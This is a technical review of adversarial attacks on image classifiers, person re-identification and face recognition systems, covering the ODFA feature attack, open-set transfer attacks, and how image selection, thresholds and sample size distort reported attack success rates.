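A large displacement of the features can still be harmless. A typical last layer computes the logits $Z=Wf+b$ from the features $f$, with fixed weights $W$ and constants $b$. If it turns 2,048 features into ten logits, the features could move in at least 2,038 independent directions without changing any logit. In a search system, the displacement matters only if wrong pictures rank above correct ones. If the similarity to the correct match drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the best wrong picture scores 0.3, the search still returns the correct match first.

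### The Opposite-Direction Feature Attack

Zheng and colleagues designed the attack in *Open Set Adversarial Examples* for such search systems. They test it mainly on person re-identification, in which a system takes a photograph of a pedestrian, called the query, and looks for the same person in pictures from other cameras. The Market-1501 dataset has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people, taken by six cameras on a university campus. They train a ResNet-50 to classify 751 of these people and test on the other 750. The network has no classes for the test people, so the system ignores the last layer and ranks the stored pictures by the cosine similarity between their features and the query's.

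An attacker could still work through the last layer by taking the most likely training identity under the network's prediction, using it as a pseudo-label in place of $y$, and pushing its logit down. This does some damage, since the logits can't change unless the features do. But the gradient moves the features away from the pseudo-label's weights, which the network fitted to somebody else. If the query shows a woman with a red rucksack and the most similar training person is a man in a red coat, the attack may suppress the red and leave the shape of the rucksack, which could be enough to find her. Pushing toward the least likely training identity has the same weakness, because the woman isn't among the training identities.

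The Opposite-Direction Feature Attack (ODFA) uses no classes:

1. Compute the query's feature vector $f(x)$ and take the opposite vector, $-f(x)$, as the goal.
2. Measure how far the altered picture $x'$ is from that goal, after scaling both vectors to length 1:

$$J(x')=\left\|\frac{f(x')}{\|f(x')\|}+\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\right\|^2.$$

3. Lower $J$ with the same kind of steps as PGD, but start from $x$ itself and move every colour value by one level per round, for 20 rounds at a budget of 16.

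The attacker needs the network and the query, but no label and none of the stored pictures. Expanding the square gives $J=2+2\cos\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$, so the loss directly measures how far the features have moved. If the features reached the goal, the similarity to every stored picture would change sign. A true match at 0.8 would drop to −0.8, and the ranking would reverse. A standard ResNet-50 can't reach that goal, because its features are averages of non-negative numbers and their cosine cannot fall below zero.

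The exact gradient of $J$ is zero at the starting image, because an image's similarity to itself is already at its maximum. Zheng and colleagues obtain a first step toward $-f(x)$ with a formula that treats the length of the feature vector as fixed. A program that also differentiates the length would need a small random change to the image before it could take a first step.

An attack succeeds if it pushes true matches down the ranking. Recall@K is the share of queries with a true match among the first $K$ results. Mean average precision (mAP) takes all the true matches into account. It averages the precision at the rank of each true match for a query, then takes the mean over all queries. If a query has two true matches, ranked first and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/4, which averages 0.75. If an attack pushes them down to ranks 11 and 50, the average falls to about 0.07.

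The table compares ODFA with three older attacks that work on class scores. Fast gradient takes one large step away from the predicted class, and basic iterative takes many small ones. CUB-200-2011 is a set of bird photographs, with 100 species for training and another 100 for testing. The figures are Recall@1 for the two search datasets and accuracy for CIFAR-10, where the training and test classes are the same. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

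| Attack | Market-1501, budget 8 | Market-1501, budget 16 | CUB, budget 8 | CUB, budget 16 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | CIFAR-10, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 88.6% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Fast gradient | 38.8% | 8.5% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| Basic iterative | 28.1% | 10.9% | 13.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Least-likely class | 29.9% | 4.9% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
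| ODFA | 11.0% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.06% |

ODFA is clearly the strongest attack on both search datasets at these budgets. On Market-1501 at a budget of 16, it also lowered Recall@10 from 97.0% to 2.9%, while the best older attack left 14.3%. At a budget of 2, however, the basic iterative attack did slightly more damage on both search datasets, perhaps because ODFA then has only two or three steps and starts where its loss is flat. ODFA was also only slightly stronger than the one-step fast gradient attack against a newer re-identification model, leaving a Recall@1 of 34.0% compared with 37.1% at a budget of 16.

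On CIFAR-10, ODFA was less effective than the basic iterative method at a budget of 4, leaving accuracy at 27.6% rather than 5.0%. ODFA pushes the features away from their original position without favoring any particular wrong class, so a correct class that starts with a much higher score can stay on top for longer. But ODFA was much better at removing the correct class from the top five. At a budget of 16, top-five accuracy was 0.8% after ODFA and at least 21% after each of the other attacks.

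Zheng and colleagues take the contrast between the datasets as evidence that ODFA is specific to open-set problems, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. On Market-1501, the older attacks use labels from the wrong list, and they act on logits although the system compares features. The top-five result suggests that acting on logits hurts the attacks even when the labels are right. Searching for people from the training set would have helped to separate the two effects.

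The search measures also supply a correct answer, which the mushroom image lacked. The people in the test set have no class, but the dataset records which other pictures show each of them, so the evaluator can tell whether a search result is right. The same could work for a CIFAR-10 network. An evaluator could store other photographs of mushrooms among pictures of other things, and count an attack as successful if a search with the altered mushroom image no longer returns them.

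### When every identity is new

Face recognition and person re-identification systems have to work for people who were not in the training data. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-Set Recognition*, attacked both kinds of system without access to the target's weights and found both vulnerable. They extended standard closed-set attacks to open-set recognition, transferred them from other models, and compared them with several random-search attacks of their own.

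For such systems, an untargeted attack succeeds when a person fails to match their own pictures. If $r$ is a reference photograph of the same person and $\tau$ now stands for the similarity needed for a match, the condition is

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(r)\big)<\tau.$$

Face recognition researchers call an untargeted attack dodging and a targeted one impersonation, in which the altered picture has to match a chosen other person. In a classifier, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but a face recognition system may match the same picture to two people, so an impersonator can succeed and still be recognised as themselves.

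Later attacks on re-identification also target features. *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) extended ODFA to five retrieval datasets and to models whose weights the attacker doesn't know. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced the Self Metric Attack, which, like ODFA, needs only the picture under attack. It also introduced the Furthest-Negative Attack, which uses pictures of other people as well and pulls the features toward those of the person furthest away in feature space.

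*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) calls earlier classification attacks inapplicable to re-identification systems. That is too strong, because those attacks reduced Recall@1 on Market-1501 from 88.6% to about 11% or less. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) still uses predicted labels to attack these systems, and scores the result by ranking.

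Defended networks are better for comparing the attacks, because all the attacks nearly eliminate correct matches on an undefended network. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) defended a ResNet-50 by training it on attacked pictures and taking several other measures. The table shows how often the first result was correct on Market-1501 at a budget of 8.

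| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| Self Metric Attack | 0.3% | 72.6% |
| I-FGSM | 2.0% | 62.0% |
| Furthest-Negative Attack | 0.2% | 55.2% |

The attack that only displaces the image's own features was the weakest against the defended network, behind even I-FGSM, which normally works on class scores. The defence trains the network on feature attacks, which may partly explain this. The Furthest-Negative Attack was the strongest, so knowing where other people's features lie seems to help an attacker.

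Zhou and colleagues also argue that re-identification loses protection when it discards the last layer. To test this, they froze the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and retrained only the last layer on unaltered images. With a ResNet-18, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 87.3% to 88.1%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8%. This loss is modest, so most of the robustness evidently lies in the features.

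### The threshold behind a failed match

Face verification, unlike ranking, needs a similarity threshold to decide whether two images show the same person, and the reported success rate depends on that threshold. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) counts a success when a pair's similarity drops below the model's threshold. In its physical tests on ten people, a conspicuous adversarial patch produced misidentification rates of 63% to 72% on ArcFace, the network used to design the patch, and 92% to 99% on FaceNet, which the attack had never used. Attacks usually weaken when transferred to another network, so the higher rates on FaceNet may mean that its threshold left these people little margin even without the patch. Comparing them with the rates measured without the patch would test this explanation.

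*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines the similarity thresholds used in studies that develop ways of altering one's own photographs so that face recognition no longer matches them. Of 13 methods published since 2021, ten used the same four thresholds, and no paper explained where the values came from. The thresholds are meant to let the system wrongly match two different people 1% of the time. With whole photographs as input, which many of the studies use, the rate was between 2.3% and 5.4%, so the thresholds were too low. This makes dodging look harder, because the similarity has to fall further, and makes impersonation look easier.

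Success rates also depended on how the image was prepared. Deployed systems usually find the face, align it to a template and crop it before computing any features. Under the studies' usual procedure, a standard transfer attack with a budget of 16 succeeded at dodging in 54.8% of cases. When the same altered files went through a realistic alignment step, the rate fell to 24.3%. An earlier attack from the same group fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

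Success rates turned out to be a poor measure of that loss. When Parlayıcı and colleagues varied the budget of the standard attack from 8 to 32, the loss ranged from 2.7 to 22.2 points. It was small at the lowest budget, where the attack hardly ever succeeded anyway, and small again at the highest, where most pictures were far enough below the threshold to stay there. The underlying change in cosine similarity was much steadier, between 0.028 and 0.037. They therefore recommend reporting the difference

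$$\Delta\cos=\cos_{\text{whole}}-\cos_{\text{aligned}},$$

where each cosine compares the altered photograph with its own unaltered version. It is negative when the usual procedure overstates the protection, and it contains no threshold.

Feature displacement measures how far an attack moves a photograph's features from those of the original, but in practice a face system compares a new photograph with a different picture of the same person, taken on another day. Two such pictures might have a similarity of only 0.6 before any attack, so a smaller drop can prevent a match. However, an attack can also move a photograph away from its original without moving it equally far from the person's other pictures. The evaluation of LowKey, a privacy tool from 2021, therefore tested whether an altered photograph still retrieved other pictures of the same person, and Parlayıcı and colleagues include a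 similar test. They also caution that the same change in cosine similarity can matter more for one network than for another. Calculating how many matches a system would miss because of that change requires a threshold and a population of faces.

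## How the choice of evaluation images changes the reported success rate

Two laboratories can run the same attack on the same classifier, score it the same way, and still report different success rates because they tested different images. Part of the difference is due to chance, which a standard formula can estimate. The rest depends on how each laboratory chose its images, which a reader can't infer from the success rate.

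*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) measures how much the choice of images affects attack success. The same group later used the adversarial images from this study to examine which incorrect classes the networks predict. Both studies used the same seven networks, including AlexNet, SqueezeNet and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, and the same 19,025 source images, 38% of ImageNet's validation set. The researchers kept only images that all seven networks classified correctly, so they excluded an image even if only AlexNet, a design from 2012, got it wrong.

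The attacks included PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and MI-FGSM, the variant with momentum. PGD and MI-FGSM both used 50 steps and a budget of 38. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and tried up to five classes if it failed, but any misclassification by another network counted as a successful transfer. Each of the seven networks served as the surrogate for the other six, so an image could transfer up to 42 times per attack.

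Images averaged about 9 transfers each for PGD, 6 for Carlini–Wagner and 28 for MI-FGSM, but individual images varied widely. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

The researchers also altered the images without an attack, using two kinds of random noise and what they call a change in contrast, which adds the same value to every pixel and so mostly changes the brightness. All three alterations stayed within the budget of 38. For 9,615 images, or 50.5%, at least one network's prediction changed. This criterion was easy to meet, because each image was tested on seven networks with up to 76 brightness shifts and several rounds of noise, and one changed prediction was enough. Still, attacks on these "fragile" images transferred far more often than attacks on the other 9,410.

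### Ten thousand random samples

Attacking 19,025 images is impractical for most studies, and 1,000 is a common choice. Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which 1,000 images are used. They drew 1,000 at random, counted how many had transferred from one network to another, and repeated this 10,000 times. They found that the highest and lowest success rates could differ by up to 12.5 percentage points.

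That sounds like a serious problem for anyone who uses 1,000 images, but a wide gap between the extremes of 10,000 samples is to be expected. If a share $p$ of all images transfers, the success rate in a random sample of $n$ has a standard error of about

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When PGD images made on ViT-L were tested on ViT-B, the average success rate was 67.2%. For samples of $n=1{,}000$ images, the standard error is 1.5 points, or slightly less because each sample contains about 5% of the 19,025 images. About 95% of samples should have success rates between 64.4% and 70.0%. Across 10,000 samples, the lowest and highest rates typically lie about 3.85 standard errors from the average, at 61.6% and 72.8%. The study reports a lowest rate of 61.7% and a highest of 74.0%.

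The table repeats this calculation for other pairs of networks, all with PGD. Only the second row has a spread of exactly 12.5 points.

| Surrogate and target | Average | Reported range | Range expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67.2% | 61.7–74.0% | 61.6–72.8% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 44.7% | 38.7–51.2% | 38.8–50.6% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 41.2–54.8% | 41.9–53.7% |
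| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 23.9–35.2% | 24.0–34.8% |

The reported ranges are 0.5 to 2 points wider than chance alone would produce, so chance explains nearly all of the spread. The third row spans 13.6 points, more than the headline figure. Two laboratories that each drew 1,000 images at random would rarely report success rates more than about 4 points apart.

The resampling test also can't show whether some images are more fragile than others. For a given attack and pair of networks, each image either transferred or didn't, and the spread between random samples depends only on the overall share that did. If 67.2% of the images had transferred by chance, the spread across the 10,000 samples would have been the same. The evidence for fragile images comes instead from the transfer counts and from comparisons between groups of images.

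### The ratio Q

One way to form such groups is by how close the network came to giving a different answer on the unaltered image. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this with the ratio $Q$, the second-highest softmax probability divided by the highest:

$$Q=\frac{F_2}{F_1}=e^{-(Z_1-Z_2)}.$$

For the earlier cat photograph, where the network gave "cat" 70% and "dog" 26%, $Q$ is 0.37. A value near 1 means the top two classes were almost tied. As the second half of the formula shows, $Q$ is the margin between the top two logits on another scale, so both measures rank a network's images in the same order.

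The researchers sorted the 19,025 images by $Q$ and repeated the sampling within the lowest and highest tenths. The table shows the average success rates of attacks from ViT-L to ViT-B.

| Attack | All images | Lowest tenth by Q | Highest tenth by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 26.7% | 12.3% | 56.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.6% | 78.4% | 91.2% |

PGD's success rate is 33 points higher in the top tenth of images than in the bottom tenth, a gap more than 20 times the standard error of a random sample. Carlini–Wagner's success rate is more than four times as high in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. The choice of images could reverse a comparison between attacks. PGD has a much higher success rate than Carlini–Wagner on the full set, but Carlini–Wagner's rate on the top tenth (56.9%) exceeds PGD's on the bottom tenth (52.6%). When PGD examples are made on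 ViT-L and tested on AlexNet, the success rate is 1.7% in the bottom tenth and 88.2% in the top tenth.

Even a moderate excess of images from the highest tenth would change the reported success rates. If that tenth supplied 30% of the test images instead of 10%, with the others drawn evenly from the rest, the PGD rate from ViT-L to ViT-B would rise from 67.2% to about 71%, and the Carlini–Wagner rate from 26.7% to about 33%. Testing more images with the same imbalance would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

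Such an imbalance can arise by accident. The usual filter for correctly classified images removes many on which the network was unsure, and it removes more when several networks must all be right. The order of the files can also cause an imbalance. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the first 1,000 photographs sorted by class cover only 20 classes, all of them fish or birds. Even with 20 randomly chosen classes, 1,000 photographs would carry less information than 1,000 from the whole set, because results within a class tend to be similar. With 50 photographs per class and a correlation of only 0.1 between results within a class, the standard error is about 2.4 times as large as the formula gives.

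The correlation between $Q$ and the number of transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.42 for MI-FGSM, so $Q$ explained at most about a third of the variation between images. The top probability alone predicted the number of transfers equally well or slightly better, with correlations of 0.61, 0.57 and 0.43. In most comparisons, $Q$ was the better predictor of how large a change the attack needed, though not for MI-FGSM.

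Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing images from both ends of the $Q$ scale to make experiments more stable. When they kept only the middle half, the spread in success rates for attacks from ViT-B to ViT-L fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points. The average success rate was still 42.0%, so the rates for 10,000 random samples from the remaining 9,511 images should range from about 36% to 48%. The reported range is 37.8% to 45.4%, which is puzzling because random sampling should produce a wider one. For attacks from ViT-L to ViT-B, the same filter reduced the spread only from 12.3 to 10.1 points, about what sampling error would produce. Removing the extremes also changes what the success rate measures, since an attacker is free to use the easiest images.

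### Other predictors of attackability

A more direct measure is the smallest change that makes a classifier alter its answer. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, call this the image's attackability:

$$\hat\delta(x)=\min\big\{\|\delta\|_\infty : C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\big\}.$$

The definition uses prediction change and needs no correct label, so it also works for a picture of a mushroom, but applying it requires attacking the image. On CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, Raina and Gales ranked images by the size of the change that a simple one-step attack needed, then compared this ranking with those from five other attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, were between about 0.82 and 0.95, so an image that is easy for one attack is usually easy for others on the same network.

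They also trained a small detector on three networks to predict attackability on a fourth without running an attack. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines how many of the target images it finds with how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.831 at finding images that were easy to attack on all four networks, while the confidence of the three networks used in training scored 0.827. For images that were hard to attack on all four, the detector scored 0.565 and confidence only 0.074. Ozbulak and colleagues similarly found $Q$ more reliable for spotting easy images than hard ones. An attack will probably succeed on an image the network classifies with low confidence, but high confidence is weak evidence that an attack will fail.

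The reason may be that confidence measures only the height of the lead and not how quickly an attack can reduce it. A recent method for object detectors takes both into account. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied attacks that make a detector miss a pedestrian. They start from $g$, the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of its threshold. They then measure $b$, the rate at which $g$ falls in the most damaging direction, and $\kappa$, the curvature in that direction. The estimated distance to the point where the person vanishes is

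$$\frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}.$$

With no curvature, this reduces to $g/b$, the lead divided by the slope, much like the earlier estimate of the change needed to reach a decision boundary. Xu and colleagues report that the estimate consistently correlates with the effort several attacks needed. Giving more attack steps to the images it marked as hard raised the success rate by up to 5.78% on a set of driving scenes. The results cover one detector design, so they support the principle but don't show how well the formula would work for classifiers.

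The slope may matter less for some classifiers. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that in networks trained to resist attacks, the logit margin closely tracks the distance to the decision boundary, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For these networks, the margin can be used to estimate that distance with less computation than an attack.

### Object Texture Intensity

All of these predictors need a trained network. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a measure that doesn't use a classifier at all. Object Texture Intensity, or OTI, is based on their observation that images are easier to attack when the main object is small or has little texture. It takes three steps:

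1. Mark which pixels belong to the main object, giving a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
2. Apply a Sobel filter $f$, a standard edge detector that measures how sharply the values change between neighbouring pixels.
3. Add up the absolute results inside the mask and divide by the number of colour values in the whole image, $CHW$:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x)=\frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\|m\odot(f*x)\big\|_1.$$

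Dividing by the size of the whole image makes OTI depend on the object's size. An object with an average edge strength of 40 gives an OTI of 4 if it fills a tenth of the image and 20 if it fills half. Images with a low OTI should be easy to attack.

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. A small or faint object gives the classifier less evidence, which leaves the image closer to a decision boundary. Adversarial changes also consist largely of fine detail, so an object with strong detail of its own may be harder to obscure.

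One study ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by OTI, attacked those ranked easiest, and compared the success rate with that for randomly selected images. The table shows the average gain in success rate for the 10% of images with the lowest OTI.

| Setting | Budget | Gain over random images |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one surrogate | 10 | 13.39 points |
| Untargeted, several surrogates | 10 | 13.55 points |
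| Targeted, one surrogate | 16 | 6.79 points |
| Networks trained to resist attacks | not stated | 12.24 points |

These gains are large for a measure that uses no information about the target. Object size alone predicted success better than texture alone, and combining the two predicted it best. The results come from a single run, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap, because a tenth of the set is 5,000 images.

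A more serious concern is that the success rate may include errors the attack did not cause. The formula divides successful attacks by all the selected images and counts any answer that differs from the correct label as a success. Liang and colleagues describe no filter for images that the target gets wrong before the attack, whereas *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only correctly classified images. Small and faint objects are harder to recognise even without an attack, as Liang and colleagues argue. Suppose a target misclassifies 20% of all images before the attack but 35% of those with low OTI, and the attack defeats half of the correct answers in both groups. The success rates would be 60% and 67.5%. More than half of the reported gain could arise in this way without any difference in how easily the images can be attacked.

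OTI is "model-free" only in the sense that it uses no classifier. For ImageNet, another neural network makes the masks by finding the most eye-catching object in each image. In a test on medical images, the masks were drawn by hand.

The mask is hard to define for images outside the label set. It is meant to mark the object that matters for the task, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has no task that involves mushrooms. An evaluator could mark the mushroom anyway, but random noise has no object to mark. An empty mask gives a noise image an OTI of zero, which predicts that the image is very easy to attack, while a mask over the whole image gives it a high OTI, which predicts that it is very hard to attack.

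### A million images from the web

The margin between the top two classes can be computed for any picture, but some common measures need a correct label. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which reviews ways of choosing images for adversarial training, defines the margin as the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one. That margin and the cross-entropy loss, another measure in the review, are both undefined when the picture shows something outside the network's classes, such as a mushroom. Entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities, needs no correct label.

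Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, show how much the reported success rate can change when the test images come from a different source. They took about three million captioned pictures from the web and removed dead links and pictures without content, such as icons. They then kept the million pictures most typical of the collection by a statistical measure. The resulting dataset, CC1M, has no ImageNet labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction.

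Under a 100-step white-box attack, the five ImageNet networks ranked highest on RobustBench kept their original prediction more than 59% of the time on ImageNet's own test images, but less than 19% of the time on CC1M. With the same networks and the same criterion, the attack's success rate roughly doubled, from less than 41% to more than 81%.

The targeted experiments of Sehwag and colleagues couldn't provide this untargeted comparison, which suggests that images from an outside source can be much easier to attack without a target too. However, CC1M isn't limited to images from outside the label set. Many of its pictures probably show dogs, cars and other things that ImageNet has classes for, and others show several objects or none that ImageNet has a class for. Some of the extra successes may only replace one poor prediction with another. Measuring the networks' margins on the unaltered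 pictures and running a control with random noise would help to show how many.

Xie and colleagues also report that the ranking of the five networks changed, but some of the differences between networks are small. On a random subset of 10,000 CC1M images, between 16.5% and 18.0% of each network's predictions stayed the same under the main attack, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for each. Three of the networks scored 16.54%, 16.64% and 16.92%, which are too close to rank them from these figures alone.

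### What a report should state

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers selected the images. "We used 1,000 ImageNet images" could describe a random sample, images from the first 20 classes or a set that seven networks all recognise. A useful description includes the image collection, the filters, the networks used for filtering, the number of images each filter removed, and whether the final selection was random. Publishing a list of the images lets others repeat the test.

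The number of images limits how precisely an evaluation can measure the success rate. At a success rate of 67%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 percentage points for 100 images, ±5 for 400, ±3 for 1,000 and ±1 for 10,000. These widths come from the normal approximation, which is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 0.4%.

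*ARMOR++* (2026), which studies attacks on fake-image detectors, is a good example of careful reporting. It gives Wilson intervals for sets of 713 and 693 images. Each method is run with three random seeds, but the three results for each image are combined by majority vote so that repeated runs aren't counted as additional images. The paper reports the variation between seeds separately.

When two attacks are tested on the same images, a comparison should pair their results image by image. Suppose attack A succeeds on 670 of 1,000 images and attack B on 700. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the difference might be due to chance. But if B alone succeeded on 50 images and A alone on 20, the paired interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, and B is very probably stronger on images like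 these. *ARMOR++* uses a paired test of this kind and corrects for making 12 comparisons.

Researchers should also report the networks' confidence on the unaltered images, preferably as a distribution of the margins between the top two classes. This shows whether a test set consists mainly of near ties. Reporting success rates separately for each band of margins would show whether one attack is better throughout or only on the easy images.

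Testing at a single budget can hide such differences. When MI-FGSM attacks were transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B, they succeeded on most images in both the lowest and highest tenths, which left little room for a gap between the two. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises success rates measured at one budget, because an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another, and describes curves that cover a range of budgets.

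Image resolution also matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared the same images at different sizes. On one dataset, the average squared change per value that an untargeted attack needed fell by a factor of about 15 as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total L2 size of the change rose by about 60%. These larger images are therefore easier to attack if the budget limits the average squared change per value, but harder if it limits the total L2 size.

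For images outside the label set, the report should also name their source dataset and explain how the researchers made sure that no listed class appears in them. The following example describes the mushroom test with invented numbers. The researchers drew 1,000 photographs at random from a named collection of 12,000 and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. Two people checked the photographs and found none of the ten classes in them. The median margin was 0.9, compared with 5.1 on CIFAR-10's test images. Random noise changed 22% of the classifier's answers, and the attack changed 71%, with an interval from 68% to 74%.

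That interval applies only to photographs from the same collection, and averaging over several collections would not make it more general. When Sehwag and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was very low for digits and very high for noise, but the average over the five outside datasets would be 47.8%. Reporting each dataset separately keeps such differences visible and doesn't require deciding what a typical image from outside the label set would be.

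## When the attacker and the target do not share a label set

Transfer attacks usually use a surrogate that learned the same classes from the same training images as the target, but a real attacker may not have such a surrogate. Without one, targeted attacks should suffer most, since the attacker's surrogate may lack the class the target is supposed to predict. An untargeted attack only has to move the image away from its correct class, and may succeed without the attacker knowing the target's other classes.

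### Different images, then different classes

Feng and colleagues tested this setting with CG-Attack, in experiments they call "open-set untargeted attack". The method combines surrogates with queries to a target that returns its scores. It first uses the surrogates to train a generative model that turns random noise into perturbations likely to fool a network on a given picture. During the attack, it keeps most of this model fixed and uses the target's responses to adjust only the noise. The model takes the picture but no class labels as input, so it may still work on a target with different classes.

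The main experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a perturbation budget of 8 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Each of four network designs served as the target in turn, with the other three as surrogates. In the closed-set test, all four networks were trained on the full training set. In Case 1, the surrogates were trained on half of the images of every class and the target on the other half. In Case 2, the surrogates were trained on five of the ten classes and the target on the other five.

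The table gives the average success rate over the four targets and the average number of queries per successful attack. Signhunter is the only listed attack that uses no surrogate.

| Attack | Closed set | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 100.0%, 53 queries | 99.3%, 100 | 98.7%, 121 |
| Signhunter | 97.7%, 189 | 99.7%, 162 | 99.5%, 149 |
| AdvFlow | 98.8%, 951 | 95.5%, 1,020 | 94.1%, 1,016 |
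| MetaAttack | 100.0%, 372 | 96.6%, 397 | 94.2%, 387 |
| TREMBA | 96.1%, 114 | 93.0%, 184 | 92.8%, 190 |
| P-RGF | 96.7%, 136 | 92.4%, 169 | 92.6%, 155 |
| Subspace | 92.5%, 236 | 94.0%, 238 | 92.2%, 277 |

Feng and colleagues report that CG-Attack's success rate dropped by 0.53 points, the least of any method that uses surrogates. They make this claim after discussing Case 2 but don't say which case it refers to, and the figure doesn't match their results for either one. CG-Attack's average drop is 0.65 points in Case 1 and 1.3 points in Case 2. Subspace also did better than CG-Attack, as its average rose in Case 1 and fell by 0.3 points in Case 2.

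With success rates this close to 100%, the query counts are more informative. CG-Attack needed 72% fewer queries than Signhunter in the closed-set test, 38% fewer in Case 1 and 19% fewer in Case 2. Having surrogates therefore helped much less when only the training images differed, and less still when the classes differed too. Signhunter also succeeded slightly more often than CG-Attack in both open-set cases.

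The comparison with the closed-set test is imperfect because the targets also changed, to models with five classes and half the training data in Case 2. Four of the five attacks that use no surrogate had a higher average success rate in Case 2 than in the closed-set test, with SimBA's rising from 80% to 91%. A change of surrogates can't explain these increases, so some of the Case 2 targets may have been easier to attack.

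The attacker in Case 2 also knows more than the name suggests. The attacker prepares without the target's classes, but needs the target's scores for them during the attack, because CG-Attack's loss compares the score for the correct label with the highest score for any other label.

Feng and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a commercial tagging service that recognises over 3,000 types of everyday object. An attack succeeded if it removed the original top three labels from Imagga's output within 500 queries. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 of 20 ImageNet pictures and SimBA, the runner-up, on 14, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Imagga covers so many everyday objects that it almost certainly shares some of ImageNet's classes, although the researchers class this test as Case 2.

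### No class in common

Attackers who can't send hundreds of queries depend more on the surrogate. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an attack can still transfer when the surrogate has none of the target model's classes. The attacks were targeted, but the paper also reports how often the target model gave any wrong answer. Because the model classified every starting image correctly, this error rate is an untargeted success rate under the conventional rule. An attack designed to be untargeted might do better.

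One study grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "big cat" for cougars, lynxes, snow leopards, jaguars and tigers. The surrogate models learned 15 of these and the target models learned the other 15. In an easier split, both sets of models had classes of dogs, cats and vehicles, though of different kinds. In a harder split, the surrogates had all four dog classes and the targets had both cat classes.

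The attacker first finds out how the surrogates' classes correspond to the target's. The target assigns one of its own labels to every image, even an image from a class it was not trained on, so the attacker runs it on some of the surrogates' training images and records the labels in a table of surrogate classes against target classes. If the target labels many lizards "snake", then "lizard" can serve as a proxy class for "snake". To get the label "snake", the attacker alters an image so that the surrogates classify it as "lizard" and hopes that the target will label it "snake".

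This step needs only the predicted labels from a limited number of queries. The correspondences were largely the same across target architectures, and many were intuitive enough to guess, such as the one between beetles and spiders.

The study compared an attack on the surrogates' class scores with one on their internal features, both with a budget of 16. It also tested attacks from ImageNet surrogates on networks trained on Places365, which has 365 scene classes. Eight of the chosen scene classes had a counterpart in ImageNet, such as "carousel", and twelve had only a related class, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite". The table averages results over all pairs tested.

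| Test | Attack on | Any wrong answer | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier split, 11 pairs | class scores | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| | features | 63.5% | 32.5% |
| Harder split, 10 pairs | class scores | 27.1% | 5.2% |
| | features | 54.5% | 21.1% |
| Places365, shared class, 8 pairs | class scores | 58.2% | 3.1% |
| | features | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| Places365, related class, 12 pairs | class scores | 57.6% | 2.3% |
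| | features | 83.7% | 26.4% |

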